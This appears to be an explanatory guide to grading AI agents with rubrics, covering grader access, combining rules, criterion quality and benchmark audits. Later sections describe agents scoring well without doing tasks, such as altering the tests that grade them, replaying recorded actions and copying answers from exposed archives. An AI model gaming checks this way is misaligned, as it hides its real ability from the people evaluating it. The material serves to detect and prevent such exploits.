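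AutoRubric wasn't given the final state, yet it did much better on OpenClaw, presumably because the trajectory contained the calls that sent the messages and created the events. The trajectory wouldn't give it this advantage if a tool had falsely reported success. The two sets of tasks and their graders differ in many ways, so we can't attribute all of Archipelago's extra errors to its snapshots.

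Giving a grader more access doesn't always make it more accurate. The researchers tested Gandalf with and without the environment's own data tools, and with and without written guidance on banking conventions. It could always open the workspace files. Its F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria it catches with the share of its rejections that are correct, stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 in all four combinations, and neither addition had a clear effect. The tools probably gave Gandalf little new information because the agents had already saved the market data and company filings they retrieved, and many criteria stated the expected value. Similarly, RewardKit, another grader that works inside the environment, scored 0.885 with its default inputs and 0.884 with the trajectory and data tools added.

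The four graders still had trouble tracing a value from one place to another, whatever kind of access they had. They made errors on 14% to 29% of the banking criteria that required it.

### The same model with and without access

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of access more directly by having the same model grade with and without tools. It contains 516 agent runs on 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office programs. For all tasks except web search, the researchers repeated the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment and let the grader explore the result.

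Average F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains were largest on presentation slides (0.31 and 0.25) and smallest on databases (0.02 and 0.06). This may be because a trajectory usually includes database commands and their results, while a list of clicks shows little about the finished slide.

Letting the grader take more steps also raised its F1, especially when it had been limited to a few. Asking it to reason for longer didn't reliably help. The choice of model still mattered, since Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.75 without tools, better than GPT-5-mini with them.

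Replaying actions works only if they have the same effect every time, and Shi and colleagues excluded office tasks whose final state was unstable. The refund shop has random timeouts and simulated customers who vary, so a replay might not reproduce the real final state.

### Before, during and after a run

How much someone can learn from a record also depends on when they look at it. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding problems in an agent's declared setup before a run, in a partial trajectory during it, and in the complete trajectory afterwards. They point out that you can't tell from a low score whether the record contains too little or the method is too weak.

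Before a run, an auditor can check whether the agent has permissions that its task doesn't need. On 1,187 setups, flagging every permission gave an F1 of 0.60, and a model judge reached about 0.70. Even a perfect check couldn't show whether the refund agent would use its permissions correctly.

During a run, the aim is to predict failure early enough to act on it. On software-engineering runs, a method that used the trajectory's length and structure had an AUROC of 0.74 after the first quarter and 0.80 at the end. But a more flexible method that used only size reached 0.79 after the first quarter. Failed runs tended to be shorter, and the length of the first quarter reveals the length of the whole run. A live monitor couldn't use this information, because the point at which a quarter of the run is over can't be identified until the run ends. On τ-bench's customer-service runs, no method reached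 0.70 even with the complete trajectory.

GPT-5.5 correctly identified the decisive mistake in 45% of 126 failed runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored 45% to 50%. The models were given at most 1,500 characters of each step, so missing text may explain some of their errors.

For the shop, these results favour using simple rules during the run, such as stopping the agent when it exceeds a spending limit, and waiting for the final state before grading the run in full.

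### The costs of a fuller record

Grading can cost more than the runs themselves. Producing the 24 banking runs in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* cost $14.36. Grading them once using Gemini 3 Flash cost $9.81 with Gandalf, $46.73 with Archipelago and $80.92 with AutoRubric, which resends the whole trajectory for every criterion. Using GPT-5.4, AutoRubric cost $189 on a single task, and the researchers stopped the test.

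Grading several criteria together saves money because the grader doesn't have to open the same files again. Reducing Gandalf's batches from 16 criteria per session to four raised the cost from $25.72 to $71.85, while F1 went from 0.880 to 0.870. The cheapest method depends on the task. On OpenClaw, AutoRubric cost $1.43 per pass, compared with $7.68 for Gandalf. The refund test could avoid most of this expense, because an ordinary program can compare a few ledger entries for almost nothing.

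A grader with access to the environment might alter what it is grading. If the shop's grader had the normal refund tool, it might call the tool to check whether an order was still refundable and so create the entry it was looking for. Gandalf therefore starts only after the agent has stopped, works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, and has no tools that can change the agent's work or the environment's data. If a grader runs checks while the agent is still working, its lookups could count towards the order tool's usage limit and cause errors that the agent would not otherwise have met.

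If the agent can edit the workspace where logs are kept, it might also add or delete entries. Claw-Eval avoids this by keeping its logs outside the workspace, and HarnessAudit uses an append-only log. Neither method detects entries that the harness failed to write. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) specifies in advance which records should exist, so the grader can detect a missing one and withhold its verdict.

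An unaltered record may still belong to the wrong run. Gao introduced faults into 48 sets of evidence and found 36 errors that a check for altered files alone had missed. All 36 were errors in how the evidence was linked to the assessment. The harness should therefore label every log entry and snapshot with the run it came from.

A log that the agent can't alter can still be wrong if a faulty tool writes it. The refund tool with the two-parcel bug could record its false confirmation in its own log. The harness should take the payment log directly from the ledger, so that the grader doesn't depend on the tool's log.

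## Writing criteria and combining them into a score

A grader that can see everything that happened still needs a rubric that defines success well. Suppose the refund shop replaces its three criteria with ten:

| What the criteria cover | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Final state | The refund is on the right order. Refunds on that order total $40. No other order has changed. |
| Process | The agent looked up the order before refunding it. It opened no other customer's order. It asked for nothing the customer had already given. |
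| Messages | The agent named the refunded item. It said when the money would arrive. It stayed polite. It wrote in the customer's language. |

In one run, the refund tool times out after sending the money. The agent calls it again without checking whether the first refund went through, and the customer receives $80. The run meets the other nine of the ten criteria.

### One refund run under three rules

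The table shows this run's scores under three rules for combining the criteria, next to the scores for a run in which the agent correctly refunded $40 but didn't say when the money would arrive.

| Rule | Refunded twice | Forgot the arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten criteria | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All ten must pass | 0 | 0 |
| All final-state criteria must pass, then average the other seven | 0 | 0.86 |

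Only the last rule separates a costly mistake from a trivial one. Under the average, 100 runs that each paid the customer twice would score 0.90, the same as 90 perfect runs and 10 that met no criteria. The average is therefore not a success rate and can't be used in place of E. The last rule comes from *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web. The test avoids this confusion by reporting both the average score and the share of tasks with a perfect score.

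Giving important criteria more weight helps less than one might expect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the run meets it and 0 otherwise. If the three final-state criteria each have a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the run with the double refund still scores 13/16, or 0.81. Its score would fall below 0.5 only if the criterion on the refund total outweighed the other nine combined.

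A rubric can also give bad behaviour a negative weight. The formula then divides by the sum of the positive weights only and keeps the result between 0 and 1. But if the other nine criteria are worth one point each, a double refund guarantees a score of zero only if its penalty is at least nine points.

Under a strict gate, a run that meets every critical criterion but none of the others scores zero, the same as a run that achieved nothing. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, found that the gate often failed to reward partial progress. It instead gives proportional credit for critical criteria and deducts at most 0.3 for failures on the others. This scoring makes sense for slides, since someone can finish a half-edited presentation. It would work badly for refunds, because the run that issued the double refund would earn credit for the two final-state criteria it met.

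For criteria with graded scores, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) takes a weighted average and caps it at the lowest score on any critical criterion. An agent that scores 0.4 on a critical criterion gets at most 0.4 overall, however well it does on the others.

Changing the combining rule can't make up for poor criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed, changed only the weighting and grouping, and found that none of the alternatives brought a consistent improvement. It compared weights and hierarchies, so it provides little evidence about gates, which matter most when a rare failure has severe consequences.

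### Twenty criteria and a grader that is 95% accurate

Requiring every criterion to pass looks like the safe choice, but it magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and the grader judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect run passes only if the grader gets all 20 right:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the grader rejects almost two thirds of perfect runs. The average for the same runs would be 0.95.

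| Number of criteria | Perfect runs that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

The true pass rate s is 0.36. The false pass rate f is very low, since a run that misses exactly one criterion passes with probability 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2%. If the agent truly succeeds in 60% of runs and misses one criterion in each of the rest, its score will be about 0.22. To raise s to 0.95, the grader would have to judge each criterion correctly 99.7% of the time.

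Grading errors in practice are seldom independent. A grader that misreads the order number may get several criteria wrong in the same run. When errors cluster like this, more of the perfect runs pass. If all the errors fell in the same runs, 95% of the perfect runs would pass.

The average has the opposite fault. With 20 equally weighted criteria, a perfect run scores 0.95 on average under this grader, and a run that misses only the criterion on the refund total scores 0.905. Random grading errors shift a single run's score up or down by about 0.05, which is as large as the gap between those two scores, so one run's score barely shows whether the agent paid the customer twice.

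Making only a few criteria critical avoids most of both problems, especially if a program checks them. The grader can compare the ledger with the correct refund almost without error, so a perfect run is very unlikely to fail the gate. A mistake in grading politeness then lowers the score by a few hundredths of a point instead of failing the whole run.

### How finely to divide the task

Splitting a criterion also changes its weight. If the shop replaced "stayed polite" with separate criteria for greeting, thanking, apologising and signing off, politeness would account for 4 points in 13 instead of 1 in 10. The double refund would then score 0.92 under the average, although the agent behaved no better.

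Overlapping criteria cause a similar distortion. An agent that refunds the wrong order fails all three final-state criteria with a single mistake, which lowers the average by 0.30, while paying twice lowers it by only 0.10. The builder should ask whether the first mistake is three times as bad.

The shop also has to decide how much of the agent's process to grade. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) reports separate scores for process and output. In one of its settings, agents turn Figma designs into working web pages. Experienced engineers wrote down the recommended workflow and turned it into criteria about visible events, such as whether the agent created a file of shared colours and fonts before it built the page components. Three AI judges graded the same 92 runs with these rubrics and with rubrics written by a language model. The judges' average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.60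 with the engineers' rubrics and 0.46 with the model's.

In this benchmark, the same document guides the agent and supplies the process criteria, so an agent that builds an excellent page in a different sequence from the document's can lose process points. For refunds, a process criterion belongs in the success rule only if breaking it is itself a failure. A ban on opening other customers' orders belongs there because opening them exposes their data. A requirement to look up the order before asking about the fault doesn't, because either sequence can lead to a good result.

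### Tests for a well-formed criterion

A criterion can cover the right subject and still be too vague to grade. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A grading model may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30. The paper's method checks each criterion for five properties. The refund examples here are invented.

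| Property | Criterion that lacks it | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Measures one behaviour | The agent was polite and refunded the right amount | A separate criterion for each |
| Doesn't contradict itself | The agent refunds every valid request at once and gets approval above $200 | The agent gets approval before any refund above $200 |
| Can be judged from the record | The agent understood the policy | The agent issued no refund after day 30 |
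| Is concrete enough to apply | The agent explained the refund well | The agent said when the money would arrive |
| Has a clear scope | The agent gave a reason | If the agent refused a refund, it gave the reason |

Roy and colleagues also tested how easily a response could earn a high score while violating a criterion's purpose. An attacking model read the criterion and tried to write such a response, a judge scored it out of 10, and another model checked every high-scoring response for a violation. The *verified fool rate* is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and violated the purpose.

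Agreement between judges was a poor guide to this weakness. One set of rubrics had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a fool rate of 52%. Another had an alpha of only 0.32 but a fool rate of 30%. Judges can agree because they all misread a criterion in the same way. The higher agreement that Gupta and Chandwani found is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

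Rewriting the criteria reduced the problem. The changes included stating what should not earn credit, replacing abstract words with observable ones, and preventing good performance elsewhere from offsetting a failure. In Roy and colleagues' own rubrics, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement hardly changed (0.531 to 0.519). The new rate is still high, but the figures are rough because when three people checked the violations the model had reported, their majority view confirmed 72.7%. The study used chat responses, so the rates may differ for agents whose actions leave records.

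Some qualities come in degrees, and a pass-or-fail criterion then forces an arbitrary cut. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, score such criteria 0, 1 or 2 and describe the behaviour that earns each level. Their 4,335 tasks make an agent choose between conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness. For each of the two values, the score is

R × Σ wᵢyᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ)

where yᵢ is the level on criterion i and R sets the scale. In the refund test, the levels for explaining a refusal might be 2 for naming the rule and the date that broke it, 1 for naming only the rule, and 0 for neither.

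A language model drafted these rubrics from two model runs for each task, one favouring each value. Psychologists had already vetted the runs, and they then proofread every rubric and rewrote the unsound criteria. Expert review can establish that a criterion concerns the right behaviour, but not that a grading model will apply it correctly, which Dong and colleagues treat as a separate question.

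### How accurately models apply criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* using RuVerBench, a collection of 2,458 cases. Each case pairs one criterion with a research report or the record of a coding agent's run, and people labelled whether the output meets the criterion. Two groups labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest. The work took about 500 hours, even though the researchers had already removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as those that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date.

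The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing gives 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length of output, in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7% | GPT-5.4, 89.4% |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |

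The best models were about as accurate as the people whose labels went into the benchmark. They are therefore reasonable graders for single criteria, but not for a long list in which every criterion must pass. If a judge recognised met criteria 89.4% of the time and its errors were independent, a run that met all 20 criteria on a list would pass only 11% of the time.

The judges' most notable errors were accepting partial evidence as full success and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one simplified example, a coding assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal passwords or mention the rule against doing so. It refused to reveal a key but mentioned the rule in its refusal. The judge still passed it on the criterion of keeping the instruction hidden, presumably because the refusal itself was correct.

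Grading models with similar accuracy made different mistakes. Among three of the leading grading models, only 16% of errors overlapped on research reports and 21% on coding runs. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs, where it often treated optional steps as required, but it was more lenient on reports. Switching the grading model may therefore change an agent's score even if the agent hasn't changed.

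Peng and colleagues also tried common ways to make judges cheaper or more accurate, using a fifth of the cases and six models:

- An instruction to be strict raised one weaker model's balanced accuracy on coding runs by 11.8 points and lowered a stronger one's by 9.2.
- Judging four or five criteria in one call lowered accuracy on coding runs for every model, often by 10 points or more. The effect on research reports was small and mixed.
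- Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same model helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes.

The loss of accuracy from grading criteria together seems to conflict with the banking tests described earlier, where sessions of 16 criteria were as accurate as sessions of four. This may be because the banking grader could open files and run checks for each criterion, whereas these judges had to judge every criterion from one reading of a long record. Builders should test batching on the grader they will use.

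Voting can make a strict rule reliable only if the judge's errors are random. In the earlier example, if the judge's 5% error rate were independent across votes, a majority of three votes would raise its accuracy to 99.3% and the pass rate for perfect runs from 36% to 86%. But a judge that misunderstands a criterion will usually misunderstand it again, and more votes from the same model won't correct that misunderstanding.

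### What happens to requirements the rubric omits

A requirement missing from the rubric has a weight of zero, so the score can't support a claim about it. Even a long rubric can have such gaps. Hua and colleagues examined a task from OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on professional work from 44 occupations. The task asks for a tool to assess the risk of applicants for government grants. Its public rubric has 54 points and covers headings, length, topics and citations, but it omits the task's requirement that the tool work for every type of applicant. The rubric also requires a yes-or-no question on every topic, although the instructions make an exception for conflicts of interest, so an answer that follows the instructions could lose points.

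Software tests are the best-studied example of a narrow rubric, because the people who maintain the software can say whether they would accept the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with judgements of whether the code was acceptable. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

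METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the tasks, so the unfinished code was still useful.

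The larger study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

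METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjustment reduced the average gap between test pass rates and acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The adjustment is the earlier formula for the score, solved for E with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change, and that they reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. The 68% comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The direction of the result looks reliable, since the tests gave higher rates in all three projects. Some evidence also suggested that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but it largely disappeared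 when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

How much of the 24-point gap is grading error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. These are false passes even if the score is meant to measure only whether the agent fixes issues. Maintainers rejected others for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and these are false passes only if the score is meant to measure whether the code is ready to merge. METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

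Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected solution for one of 27 issues.

### Checklists and overall judgements

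GDPval's main score avoids the problem of missing criteria by using the overall judgement of experts, who compare a model's work with a human professional's and say which is better. An expert can notice that a risk assessment tool ignores half the applicants even if no written criterion covers this. In the results that Hua and colleagues cite, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as at least as good as the professional's.

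But a comparison only ranks the model's work against one piece of human work, and both could be unusable. It also gives the developer little idea of what to fix, and someone has to pay experts again for every new model. The maintainers accepted 68% of the code that their own projects had merged, which suggests that overall judgements vary too. With an itemised rubric, people can at least see which criterion caused a disagreement.

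Medical schools have debated the same choice for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), trainees move between stations, each with a simulated patient or task. Examiners score them with a checklist of specific actions, a global rating of overall performance, or both. Regehr and colleagues found in 1998 that experts' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and had better evidence of validity. Adding a checklist didn't improve the ratings.

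One explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness, while an expert may need fewer steps. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known version of this criticism. Twenty years later, Wood and Pugh noted that the belief rested mainly on a study with two psychiatry stations. When they examined 27 stations taken by doctors in their first four years of specialist training, they found only one where global ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not, and 13 where both rose equally.

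The quality of the checklist probably explains part of the disagreement. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014), checklist scores had poor reliability and a correlation of only 0.19 with global ratings. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier research on physical examinations, in which checklists limited to findings that distinguish between the possible diagnoses gave more generalisable scores than checklists of everything a doctor might do.

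For agents, this favours a short list of criteria that separate good runs from bad ones. If every agent looks up the order before refunding it, a criterion for that step adds a point to every score without helping to rank the agents. A criterion for a rare and dangerous failure should stay even if every agent passes it, preferably as part of the gate, where it can't raise the average.

The refund shop can use both methods. A rubric takes less effort for routine scoring, and checking facts in the ledger requires little expert opinion. Overall judgements are more useful on a small sample, where they can reveal what the rubric missed. Gupta and Chandwani used human preferences this way, and those preferences supported the main division in their ranking of agents.

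### Drafting, piloting and revising a rubric

The following procedure draws on these studies. The numbers of runs are suggestions for a test about the size of the shop's.

1. Write down what success means, then list every requirement in the policy, the task instructions and the claim. For each one, either plan a criterion or narrow the claim.
2. Turn each requirement into a criterion about one observable behaviour. State when it applies and which record the grader should check. Describe the levels if it allows partial credit.
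3. Mark the failures that nothing should offset. Keep this list short, and have a program check them wherever possible. Confirming by hand that a model judge errs less than 0.3% of the time would take about 1,000 verdicts without a mistake.
4. Choose a combining rule and try it on invented runs before any real ones. Include a perfect run, a run with one serious failure, a run with one trivial failure, and a run in which the agent does nothing. If the scores come out in the wrong order, change the rule or the criteria.
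5. Collect about 50 real runs from agents of different ability. Two people who know the work should first judge each run as a whole, without seeing the rubric, and then grade it independently with the rubric.
6. Look at the disagreements. If the two graders differ on a criterion, its wording is probably unclear. If they agree that a run is bad but the rubric passes it, look for a missing criterion or a combining rule that hides the failure. If the rubric rejects a run that both consider good, look for a requirement that doesn't matter.
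7. Compare the model grader with the agreed verdicts, one criterion at a time. Record its true and false pass rates, because a single accuracy figure can hide a grader that is consistently strict or lenient.
8. Revise the rubric and check it on runs that nobody used for the revision. Then give it a version number and regrade the old runs whenever the rubric or the grading model changes, so that a new score reflects a change in the agent.

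## Finding ways to score well without doing the task

Builders usually revise a rubric using runs from agents that tried to do the task. A test can grade those runs accurately and still pass an agent that doesn't do the task. Suppose a quarter of the simulated customers want refunds that the policy forbids, and the grader checks only the ledger. An agent that never answers anyone leaves the ledger unchanged, so it passes every run with those customers and scores 0.25.

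### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* by Zhu and colleagues focuses on task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the intended ability. Shortcuts violate this because an agent without the ability can pass, and impossible tasks violate it because an agent with the ability can't. Outcome validity means that an agent that passes did the task. The checklist also covers what developers report alongside their scores.

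The audit that found flaws in each kind of validity in seven of ten benchmarks also found limitations in the reporting of all ten. Eight were reported without any mention of weaknesses in their design or implementation, and nine without results for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

The counts are a poor measure of severity, because they include benchmarks that failed a single check. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, failed only one check of task validity, because its prompt didn't state the versions of tools such as Python. But in SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could reach and change the tests that graded it, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. The audit describes the benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and their developers may have repaired them since.

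The idle agent on τ-bench shows how the two conditions overlap. Zhu and colleagues treat its success as a failure of task validity, because the agent doesn't need to know any ticket rules to pass. But the checks that τ-bench missed are on the outcome list, because an unchanged database isn't enough to show that a task was done. Either way, readers have to compare any airline score with the 38% that the idle agent earns, and any retail score with its 6%.

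### Four trial runs

Before testing a real agent, the builder can try four kinds of run whose correct results are already known. These runs cost little because they don't need a model to act as the agent.

| Trial run | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution: a script that takes the correct steps | Pass | An impossible task, a faulty tool or a grader that is too strict |
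| Idle agent | Fail | Criteria that an untouched environment already meets |
| Plausible but wrong answer | Fail | A grader that checks for signs of success that a failed run can also produce |
| Replay of a recorded success, with no attention to what comes back | Fail once the details of the task change | A task that an agent can pass without reading it |

The first two use known values of E in the earlier formula, score = E·s + (1 − E)·f. Reference solutions have E = 1, so their score is the true pass rate s. An idle agent has E = 0 if every task requires an action or a reply, so its score is the false pass rate f. Each rate applies only to runs of that kind, so a grader that rejects every idle run may still pass an agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund.

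Four of the ten audited benchmarks had no reference solution, meaning a program that could solve all their tasks. A reference solution is useful, but it can hide a misleading instruction. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis. The instruction asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grading script searched for the drugs' names. A reference solution written to suit the script would pass, even though an agent that followed the instruction would fail. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has auditors consider whether a competent developer who read only the instruction could reasonably discover the expected approach. The refund shop could check this by having a colleague who hasn't seen the rubric settle a few of the requests.

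The shop can stop the idle agent from passing by requiring a refusal that gives the reason. But an agent that refuses every request and cites the 30-day rule would still pass all the forbidden ones. No criterion for single runs can prevent this, because the agent gave the right answer on those requests. The shop should therefore report success on allowed and forbidden requests separately, so that an agent with 0% on allowed requests and 100% on forbidden ones doesn't just get an overall score of 0.25.

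Plausible wrong answers take the most work to prepare because the builder has to think of them, but they can expose flaws in a grader. CVE-Bench tests attacks on vulnerable websites. For one kind of attack, its grader looked for a certain command in the database log, but a command could appear there without having run. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. On τ-bench, an agent that copied out the whole database would pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because the grader only checks whether the required text appears somewhere in the reply.

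For the refund test, the builder can start from the reference solution and introduce one mistake at a time: refunding the customer's other order, refunding the same kettle twice, or promising a refund without issuing it. Each version should fail on the criterion that its mistake violates. If it fails only on some other criterion, the grader probably caught the mistake by luck.

Early runs with real agents can reveal problems that none of the scripts anticipated. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns, such as agents that fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones. In CVE-Bench, agents kept passing one type of attack because it had an unintended route to success. Closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%. A builder can also use an agent to search for such routes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and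 reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a task. Repeated repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks to under 10% on four of the benchmarks.

### A recording that matched a frontier model

The replay test comes from D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They studied agents that operate a computer or phone by looking at the screen and clicking, tapping and typing. For each task, they saved the actions from one successful run by a leading model. A script of about one megabyte then repeated those actions without looking at the screen.

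| Benchmark | Source model | Model's success rate | Replay's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks that vary) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The MobileWorld figures cover 96 of its 201 tasks, because the researchers couldn't run the others reliably.

The replay works on the first two benchmarks because every attempt at a task begins from the same state. Buttons are in the same places and files have the same names, so repeating the clicks nearly always produces the same result. The refund test could have this weakness even though its simulated customers phrase their messages differently each time. If the twelfth customer always has a broken kettle under the same order number, a script can send the recorded messages and issue the recorded refund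 without reading the customer's replies, and the ledger will still be correct.

D'Oro and colleagues prove that in a perfectly repeatable environment, the expected score of a replay script equals the source model's *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the model succeeds on a task with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.4 on every task and five recorded attempts at each, the script would score about 0.92. With enough attempts, its score would approach 1 on any benchmark where the model has some chance of solving every task.

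The formula also makes the half-point lead on OSWorld less surprising, because with k = 1 the script's expected score equals the model's success rate. The important finding is that OSWorld is repeatable enough for a script that can't read a screen to match a model that can. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the successful actions that the script replays. But the score alone doesn't show whether an agent worked out what to do or had the solutions in its training data, and D'Oro and colleagues consider this a problem for any score from a fixed environment.

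To address this, DigiWorld varies the starting state of its 15 imitation phone apps and 387 kinds of task. It changes the task details, the stored data, the app's appearance and the opening screen, which gives over 3.2 million combinations. The replay still succeeded on simple navigation, such as opening the contacts list, where the button doesn't move, but it failed almost completely when the right action depended on the data.

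Changing the details can also break a task. If the refund test shifts a delivery date by three weeks, a valid request may fall outside the 30-day limit, and the old expected answer becomes wrong. DigiWorld therefore uses programs to reject any combination whose data are inconsistent or whose task is impossible or already complete at the start. The shop could calculate the expected refund from the values it puts in the order record, so that the two always change together.

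Variation makes it harder to judge how precise a score is. In a simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time contained it only 17% of the time when they accounted only for differences between repeated runs. That rose to 56% when the intervals also accounted for differences between combinations, and to 95% when they accounted for differences between tasks as well. Ten runs with each of ten customers are therefore much weaker evidence than one run with each of a hundred.

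### From exposure to a misleading score

A replay is one kind of shortcut, and Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to analyse shortcuts in general in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* They say a test has *protocol validity* if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. When a test lacks it, they trace the failure through three steps: the test exposes something that can raise the score, the agent uses it, and readers take the resulting score as evidence of the ability.

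Suppose the shop draws its test requests from last year's chats. Real staff can search old chats, so the builder gives the agent the same archive, which includes the test cases and what staff decided in each (exposure). The agent finds the customer's old chat and copies the decision (use). The shop then takes the pass as evidence that the agent can apply the refund policy (misleading score). Staff would also use the archive this way, but it won't contain the answers to next year's requests.

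All three steps matter for deciding whether a score is wrong. If the agent never searches the archive, or reads the old decision but doesn't use it, the exposure needs fixing but the run still counts. A score can also mislead without the middle step, as when a grader gives full marks to an empty answer even though the agent used nothing.

Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

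where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. The shop can remove the tested cases from the archive, keep the rest, and run the test again. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.60, G is 0.20. With a hundred independent runs each time, chance could shift that estimate by about 0.12 in either direction.

G can be part of either gap. The copied refunds in this example are correct, so the grader made no mistake. The 0.20 is therefore part of the environment gap, and a better rubric would not stop the agent from copying from the archive. If the agent had instead passed by changing the grader's list of expected refunds, the inflation would be part of the grading gap.

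The exposures fall into five groups. The examples and repairs here are for the refund shop.

| What the test exposes | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A source of answers | Old chats that contain the test cases | Remove those cases |
| Hidden test material | Expected refunds stored where the agent can read them | Keep them outside the environment until the run ends |
| A pattern in how the builder made the tasks | Order numbers that reveal which requests are forbidden | Assign the numbers at random |
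| Feedback during the run | A message that reports whether a refund matches the expected one | Withhold the verdict until the end |
| A weakness in the grading | A missing ledger that counts as a correct one | Reject incomplete records |

### What the audit of 2,385 runs found

Shao and colleagues used this scheme to audit 2,385 finished runs from 15 benchmarks. Their method, HackDetect, first picks out suspicious events in a run's record. A model judge, by default GPT-5.5, decides whether each event shows an exposure, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The judge must cite the exact place in the record, and HackDetect then checks the citations against the trajectory, the submitted work and the grader's output.

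The method found support for a shortcut or grading fault in 431 runs (18%). That average is nearly meaningless because the researchers selected the runs in different ways.

| Runs | Number audited | Supported findings |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (passing runs only) | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| Five benchmarks where the researchers had preselected suspicious runs | 478 | 55 (11.5%) |
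| Nine other sets of runs | 1,377 | 21 (1.5%) |

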